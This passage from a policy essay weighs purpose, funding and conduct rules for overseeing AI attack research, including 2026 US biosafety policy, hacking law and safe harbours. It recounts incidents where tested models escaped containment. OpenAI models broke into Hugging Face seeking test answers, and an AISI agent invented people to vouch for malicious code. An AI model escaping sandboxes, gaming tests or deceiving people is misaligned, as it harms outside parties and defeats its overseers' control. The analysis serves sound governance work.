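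Suppose the invented university team is American and its tool does count. The team could probably send the log of successful attacks to the company that makes the agent, even if the company is abroad, because that is vulnerability disclosure. Giving the same log to the defence contractor six months early would not be disclosure, because the contractor has no duty to fix anything, so whether the team needed a licence would depend on where the contractor was and what the team had reason to know about its plans. The rule therefore distinguishes between the two recipients, which the team's purpose statement would not do.

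Even the exemption for disclosure works less well for AI, because it depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw, and often nobody can. Sharing an unfixed weakness with foreign colleagues so that everyone can look for a defence is useful, but the researcher might struggle to show that those colleagues are responsible for fixing anything.

### Biology: conditions on federal money

The US government oversees dangerous biology mostly through grants, which it can threaten to stop paying. No general federal law covers laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It controls who may possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. Otherwise, federal policy mostly does not apply to privately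 funded laboratories.

The main dispute is over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. They may do it to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. Nearly all would say their purpose is protective, and few people doubt their sincerity. The danger is that the altered germ escapes or someone else copies the method.

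The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined and replaced three earlier policies. It divided risky research into two categories. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, a project fell into the first category if it involved a listed germ or toxin and researchers expected a listed result, such as making the germ more harmful. The second category covered work that might create or enhance a germ capable of causing a pandemic. Institutions that received no federal funding got only voluntary guidance.

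Critics thought the earlier policies had let too much through. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during a pause that began in 2014, and that the panel set up under the 2017 policy never reviewed those experiments and examined only a handful of others. NIH officials have denied that the Wuhan work met the official definition. Both sides knew who had funded the work and what the researchers said it was for, so they disagreed about what counted as a dangerous experiment.

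The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which never took effect. Its replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

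### The 2026 replacement

The new policy drops the list of germs but keeps a list of outcomes. Federal agencies cannot fund research on any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. These outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one.

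The word "seeks" makes purpose part of the definition, but a good purpose doesn't exempt research. A scientist who aims at a forbidden result can lose funding even if the experiment is unlikely to work. A scientist with no such aim is still covered if the experiment carries a substantial risk of producing one. Reviewers should, however, weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medicines or vaccines.

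Before applying for a grant, lead scientists must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and a review group at the institution first weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, they then write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from meeting the definition. A national panel of officials and experts, independent of the project, aims to advise the agency within 90 days. Scientists whose funded work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours.

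The policy also lets the national panel audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Scientists who answer falsely or fail to recognise a dangerous result can lose current funding and up to five years of future grants. Punishing the failure to recognise a danger seems harsh, given how often researchers miss the risks of their own work. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that institutions could face claims for defrauding the government.

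A separate rule bars agencies from funding life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern, however harmless the experiment. Key staff must also disclose support from all non-federal sources.

It is too early to say which research the policy catches, because institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings that the ban could leave the country less ready for an outbreak. The wording is vague partly because the policy replaced a list of germs with a list of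 outcomes. The new list can cover germs that nobody has made yet, which the old one left out, but it is harder to apply because scientists have to predict their own results.

A regulator of AI security research would face a harder version of the same choice. It could list known attacks, such as prompt injection, but the list would soon be out of date. It could instead list outcomes, such as taking over many agents at once, but researchers would then have to forecast what a tool could do with models that don't exist yet.

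### The private money gap

The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to look for risky projects that other funders support, and to report them to their main federal funder every year. A company laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, with a warning that refusing could affect later applications. The policy does not ban privately funded research. According to a footnote, a ban would take a new law, and officials will explore the options.

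If a rule on AI attack research copied this design, the invented team's university would have to report the project if it had federal grants for related work, even if the AI company paid for the whole project. The AI company could build the same tool in its own laboratory without reporting it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raised this objection to copying biology's rules for AI, and the 2026 policy only partly resolves it. Conditions on grants also wouldn't stop a criminal who has no grant, like the false customer in the test of DNA suppliers.

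Biology's regulators can also control physical materials, for example by inspecting a freezer and requiring a licence for what is in it. An attack tool, however, can be on a thousand computers an hour after its release. Suspending the team's funding at that point would punish the team without recovering the tool.

The policy has few rules about AI itself. It prohibits research done purely on computers, including the design of new germs, only if a person, institution or country of concern is involved. If a scientist proposes to make such a germ, the ordinary rules apply. A group of officials will monitor how AI and biology develop together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban AI from hazardous projects.

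### The test itself, or an addition to it?

| | Main test | Part played by purpose | Part played by the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review | Would publication help foreign governments protect their codes or break American ones? | Very little | A federal grant gave officials an early look and a way to impose conditions |
| Export controls since 2017 | What did somebody design the item to do? | Disclosure is exempt; a known plan for unauthorised use rules out ACE | None, unless the funder is also a recipient |
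| Biology policy of 2026 | What could the experiment produce? | Aiming at a forbidden result is enough for a ban, but a good aim is no defence | Federal money brings the project or institution under the policy |

In all three fields, reviewers first asked what the work could do. This made the number of cases manageable, at least in principle, for the same reason that the imaginary reviewers with 10,000 forms did better when they looked only at the most dangerous tools. It also let honest researchers with harmless work often stop after the first question.

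Asking about purpose was most useful in export control, where it was used to exempt people from the rules. The 2015 draft failed largely because it did not adequately exempt researchers who were reporting flaws. Someone could lie to use the exemption for disclosure, but they would have to send the information to somebody responsible for fixing the flaw, so they would have little to gain.

Supporters of disclosure want to draw conclusions from who funds a researcher, but officials in biology and cryptography seldom did this. They used federal grants as leverage over researchers, and had much less power over those without one. Both histories therefore offer little evidence about how well a declaration would reveal whether a hostile government is paying for an attack tool.

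The clearest exception is biology's ban on countries, institutions and people of concern, which applies even if no one has found the experiment dangerous. But that ban restricts who does the research and where, and the funder is the US government. Banning AI attack research because of who else funded it would go further than any of these rules.

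## Would rules on conduct work better?

The main alternative to asking researchers about their motives is to regulate how they work. A conduct rule applies equally to a charity, a defence contractor and a student, and an inspector can check most of what it requires. Conduct rules also address what went wrong in the summer of 2026, when organisations with protective aims and well-known sponsors tested the hacking skills of AI models, and the models attacked computers outside the tests.

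But a team that builds an attack tool on its own computers may break no conduct rule until it uses the tool. And although hacking law is mainly about conduct, prosecutors still consider purpose when they decide whether to charge someone.

### What researchers would have to do

Most conduct rules for security research combine four duties, each of which is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software.

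| Duty | What an inspector could check | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether the owner agreed to the test | Nobody else has to agree if researchers attack their own copy of a downloaded model |
| Containment | Whether the test can reach outside systems, and who is watching it | A capable agent may find a way out |
| Care | Whether the team stopped once it had proved the flaw | The proof may itself be a reusable attack |
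| Disclosure of flaws | Whom the team told, and when | There may be no fix, and no single company to tell |

Anthropic's policy for outsiders who test its systems covers most of these. According to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They must not copy or delete data, and they must notify the company before publishing. But the policy also defines good faith as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, so it combines conduct rules with a purpose test.

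### Purpose in American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For years judges disagreed about whether it covered people who had permission to use a system but used it for a bad reason. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that treated an improper purpose as a possible violation and three that didn't.

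The split affected whether some attacks on AI were legal. For example, a researcher might pay for access to a model, send it thousands of ordinary queries and use the answers to build a copy. In the three courts that read the law more narrowly, this was probably legal, because the researcher had not bypassed a technical barrier. In the other four the answer was less clear, because the company's terms of service might forbid reverse engineering. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that merely fooling a model into giving a wrong answer was unlikely to cause legal trouble in any of these courts.

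The Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court ruled six to three that he hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because his job gave him access to the database, whatever his reason for using it.

So a bad purpose no longer turns permitted access into a crime under this law. A year later the Justice Department brought purpose back, this time in researchers' favour. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* explains that the department had long held this position informally. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy of May 2022, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that:

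- the researcher accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw
- the researcher worked in a way designed to avoid harm to people
- the researcher used the findings mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

Purpose is only one of the policy's conditions, and funding isn't among them. A prosecutor can also judge purpose much more easily than someone reading an application form could, because by the time a case is reviewed the researcher has left emails and logs and has done something with the flaw. The policy's example of bad faith is looking for security holes to extort the owner, and a ransom demand is good evidence of that.

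The policy also protects some testers who break a company's rules. Prosecutors will not bring a case just because someone violated the terms of a website that is open to the public. A researcher who uses an ordinary account to make a chatbot misbehave therefore probably doesn't risk a federal charge for that alone. But if the company sends a clear letter withdrawing access and the researcher carries on, the department will treat the researcher as unauthorised. A company that dislikes a critic's results can therefore make further testing much riskier just by sending a letter.

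Researchers can't rely on the policy in court, because it guides prosecutors and creates no legal right. It also has no effect on private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It may not cover all research on AI either, because the definition is about security flaws, and a chatbot that gives racist advice may not have one.

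### The copyright exemption

The Justice Department took its definition of good faith from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the government can grant exemptions, and security researchers have one.

In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another exemption, this one for "trustworthiness" research on AI. It would have protected people who study biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, though another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had taken a different view. The government adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations, according to the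 U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but thought the petitioners' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. If a company closes a researcher's account, an exemption from that law won't reopen it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* presents this reasoning as partly good news, because it helps to confirm that common red-teaming techniques don't violate section 1201.

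The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round in June and issued its proposed rulemaking on 28 October. On the usual cycle, new exemptions would arrive in late 2027.

### Portugal, Germany and Britain

Portugal has gone further than the United States by putting protection into its criminal law. Under Decree-Law 125/2025, of December 2025, people who break into a system to find flaws commit no offence if they meet strict conditions. They must do no more than necessary, avoid damage and disruption, and promptly report the flaw to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not use phishing or steal passwords, and they must delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

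Under Portugal's conditions, the researcher must be trying to improve security and may not seek any financial benefit beyond normal professional pay. The condition on pay is narrower than asking for a list of funders, and more useful, because it separates a salaried tester from someone who wants to sell the flaw. However, the conditions suit ordinary software better than AI, because the ten-day period never starts if nobody can repair the weakness.

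Germany's justice ministry published a draft with a similar aim in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days and the draft went no further under that government. In Britain the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who met certain safeguards. The following July the law firm Mishcon de Reya still thought that a well-meaning organisation that broke into a computer would have to hope that prosecutors chose not to charge it (Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026)).

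### A promise from the companies

Companies can themselves remove some of the risk researchers face. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow their published rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour).

Both depend mainly on conduct. Researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for 90 days. Anyone could claim protection without applying for it, and in a dispute, someone would judge afterwards whether the researcher had followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help criminals, because they would be found to have broken the rules.

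Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "sole discretion" to judge it. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to restrict research on the grounds that it was against the companies' interests, and to reinstate researchers they had wrongly penalised.

Protecting researchers' accounts is harder than promising not to sue them, because the company's filters have to distinguish researchers from attackers while the work is going on. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Another solution is to let suspended researchers appeal to an independent body. Advance approval would bring back some vetting by purpose, but the company being tested wouldn't do the vetting.

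The proposal had some early success. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a framework under which companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support the researchers if someone else does. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", a gap the framework is meant to fill. The framework is voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing.

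No company can promise that the police won't act. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would need the state's protection for some tests, such as prompting a model for illegal images. Britain's plan for authorised testers addresses this problem.

### How many researchers hold back?

The case for safe harbours assumes that legal risk deters useful research, but the evidence for this in AI is thin. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They heard of people who studied milder attacks than they wanted to, waited for somebody else to go first, or shared results only with close contacts. They call the sample imperfect, partly because it left out anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

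Larger surveys exist for neighbouring fields. In 2015 the NTIA surveyed just over 400 security researchers, and 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a software maker to disclose a flaw. In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 people who studied social media. Together they had cancelled, paused or redirected more than 100 projects on X, and most of them feared that the company would sue. X had also started charging heavily for its data, so fear of a lawsuit was only part of the explanation. In both surveys, people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

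American courts have accepted that such fears can be reasonable. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Sessions* wanted to test whether websites discriminated against users, which required breaking the sites' terms of service. In 2018 a federal judge let them challenge the hacking law before anyone had prosecuted them.

These surveys are evidence against vague or harsh conduct rules, since the respondents feared punishment for how they worked. They don't show that questions about purpose and funding would deter fewer people. The China Initiative's prosecutions over funding forms left many scientists reluctant to apply for federal money. Either kind of rule can deter research if researchers can't tell what would break it.

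### Ten state bills that leave researchers out

American states have mostly regulated AI developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, by Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, covers ten bills from seven states. Four are now law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten creates an offence or any liability for researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for them.

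The bills could still affect researchers indirectly. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, which gives those developers another reason to refuse a request that might be either an attack or an authorised test. Disclose.io says that this is an inference, and that companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

One objection is that the bills concern disasters far larger than anything an ordinary test would cause. Most of them set a threshold of more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds high thresholds in all the current American bills. Disclose.io replies that companies comply by restricting any capability that might lead to such a disaster, long before one happens.

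Whether a rule on conduct covers authorised testing depends on its wording. A bill in Michigan covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester with the owner's permission. California and several other states cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes most human testers, but might still cover an automated tool on an authorised job.

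Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without permission, or beyond the permission given, that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorised test isn't a cyberattack under this definition, so nobody has to ask the tester's reasons. But the definition only excludes authorised tests from the risks that a developer must plan for. Stopping the developer from blocking those tests would take a safe harbour.

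### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a closed test environment whose only link to the outside was restricted. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the models found a weakness in that link on 9 July and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,000 actions there in under two days.

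OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to. They were trying to score well on a test and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers (Mishcon de Reya). According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July.

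Other cases soon came out. Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Irregular, the red-teaming company, had mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models, believing it was in a simulation, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta reported a similar intrusion (CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular said that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had broken out of a closed environment.

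The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that its tests would resemble a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human volunteer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

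### Would the three questions have helped?

All of these organisations could have given truthful, reassuring answers on a purpose form. They wanted to know how dangerous the models were so that they could protect people, and they planned to use the results in safety decisions. Their sponsors were AI companies and the British government. A reviewer who saw only those answers would have had no reason to object to any of the tests.

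Irregular had even disclosed its interests in detail in Gekker and colleagues' agenda, but such disclosure has no bearing on whether somebody has disconnected a test from the internet.

The failures were in containment, supervision and the limits that testers set. OpenAI relied on a barrier that its models could get through. Irregular's environments were not closed as it had intended. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, hadn't told the agents what they could do with their internet access, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider that access as models improved. OpenAI has since promised to review the conduct of outside tests, specifically how it agrees their scope, isolates and monitors them, decides when to stop, and notifies people afterwards.

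Disclosure was uneven too. Google's models had broken into three outside systems during Irregular's tests in May. Willison notes that Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. In each case the model had stopped once it determined that the system belonged to a real company, and Google didn't think the incidents warranted an announcement. A clear duty to disclose would not have left that decision to Google.

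Still, the incidents also raise doubts about conduct rules. The testers were among the most expert in the world, and most already intended to keep their models away from outside systems. A legal duty to do so would have added a penalty, but it wouldn't have revealed the faulty connection. Instructing the agents may not be enough either. When AISI later replayed its scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Somebody has to inspect the test environment before a dangerous test starts. This is also prior review, but of something a technician can test.

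### Could anyone be punished?

Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI and compares the case to the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction in 1991. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors have a plausible argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. A company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet might count as reckless.

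The comparison has a weakness, because Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, although he misjudged how fast it would spread, while OpenAI tried to contain its models. The law requires intentional access as well as reckless damage, and it's unclear whose intention would count when a model acts on its own. No court has ruled on this. British law may have the same gap, since the basic offence requires somebody to intend unauthorised access (Mishcon de Reya).

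Hugging Face seems unlikely to force a decision on this, since its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some members of Congress want new duties instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)).

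Cohen and colleagues advise companies to protect themselves by recording every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. A regulator could require the same record from everyone who runs dangerous tests. Researchers would then declare facts about the test instead of their motives.

### A malicious team working in private

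Suppose thieves download an open model and build an agent that breaks into banks. They test it only on their own computers, disconnected from the internet, and publish nothing. Until the robbery, they would comply with every duty in the table above, probably more carefully than some of the testers in 2026, so a conduct rule would catch them only after they had attacked somebody.

Criminal law fills part of this gap because some offences depend on purpose. In Britain it is an offence to make a hacking tool intending someone to use it to commit a computer crime. But the police first have to know that the tool exists, and then they need evidence of the intention.

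Asking about purpose would help earlier than conduct rules would only if the thieves needed something from whoever asked. Thieves who wanted a grant or a restricted model would have to fill in a form and might make a mistake that exposed them, but those with their own money and a downloaded model would never see the form. Purpose-based oversight therefore has a small advantage over conduct rules, and that advantage shrinks as freely available models improve.

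Purpose does matter when honest people need help quickly. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with commercial AI models, the safety filters blocked them because the material looked like an attack. A conduct rule would not have helped them, because they needed someone to recognise that they were the victims.

### A combined rule

A regulator could use conduct rules for everybody and add a few questions for the most dangerous projects. No government is known to have adopted this combination. It might work as follows, with the time limits as examples:

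1. Every team doing attack research gets authorisation, contains its tests, monitors them, and reports serious flaws to someone who can act on them.
2. The team measures what its tool can do, and measures again whenever it changes the underlying model. If the tool stays below a published threshold, the team has no form to fill in.
3. Above the threshold, the team tells a reviewer in confidence how it will contain the tool, who will receive the tool and the findings, on what dates, who pays, and what the funders get in return. It states its purpose in a sentence.
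4. The reviewer inspects the containment and decides within 20 working days, with written reasons. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the team may proceed.
5. The team can appeal to different people, who have another 15 working days.
6. Anyone who knowingly gives a false answer about a fact faces a fine and loses public funding for several years. Corrections carry no penalty if the team makes them within ten days of a change.

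The threshold avoids most of the review work. Of the 10,000 imaginary projects, 400 are dangerous enough to need a form. If each review takes one person three days, the 400 would occupy five or six full-time reviewers, and the full 10,000 would need about 136. The purpose statement is short because a reviewer can't check it.

The American government has already adopted a capability threshold for models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to assess models' hacking abilities and decide which should count as "covered frontier models". The assessment process is classified, but developers can ask whether a model qualifies. A threshold for attack tools would need published criteria or a similar way to ask, since a small team can't comply with a limit it doesn't know. The order also says that its section on models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models,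 so the government would probably be reluctant to require prior review of research.

The reviewer should not work for the company under test. Longpre and colleagues' idea of using universities and other independent bodies would fit here, though few of these have staff who can inspect a test environment. Urgent work, such as reproducing an attack that criminals are already using, would need a faster route, perhaps like the 72-hour procedure in China. If permission were automatic after a deadline, overworked reviewers would let some bad projects through, but without a deadline researchers could wait as long as Rivest did for his grant.

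### The invented project under the combined rule

The first version of the university team's tool attacks a single AI agent in a mock office with invented emails. The AI company has agreed to the tests. The tool falls below the threshold, so the team only has to follow the conduct rules. The team cuts the mock office off from the internet, checks that none of the made-up companies has a real website, and arranges for someone to watch the runs and stop them if necessary.

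Eight months later, the tool can mislead agents from three other companies without any changes, which takes it over the threshold. The team can keep working inside the mock office, but it must not give the tool or the log to anyone until the reviewer decides. All three funders have now said yes, and the team sends in the contracts. The council wants the code published, the contractor wants the log six months early, and the AI company wants its veto.

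The reviewer would probably let the research continue but change the terms. The reviewer would remove the veto, at least for failures that affect other companies' customers, and let the contractor have the log only after the developers of the affected agents have had time to respond. The reviewer would also want the team to withhold the part of the code that learns new attacks. The team would appeal that request on the grounds that similar code is already public, which the appeal panel could check.

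Hiding the agreement with the contractor would put the team's public funding at risk, so the university would have a strong reason to prevent it. If the contractor had made its offer after the review, the team would have ten days to report it.

Measurement is the weak point, because a team that wanted to avoid the form could choose never to try its tool on other companies' agents, then truthfully report that it had no evidence of wider danger. The regulator would have to specify which tests a team must run, and keep changing them as the agents changed.
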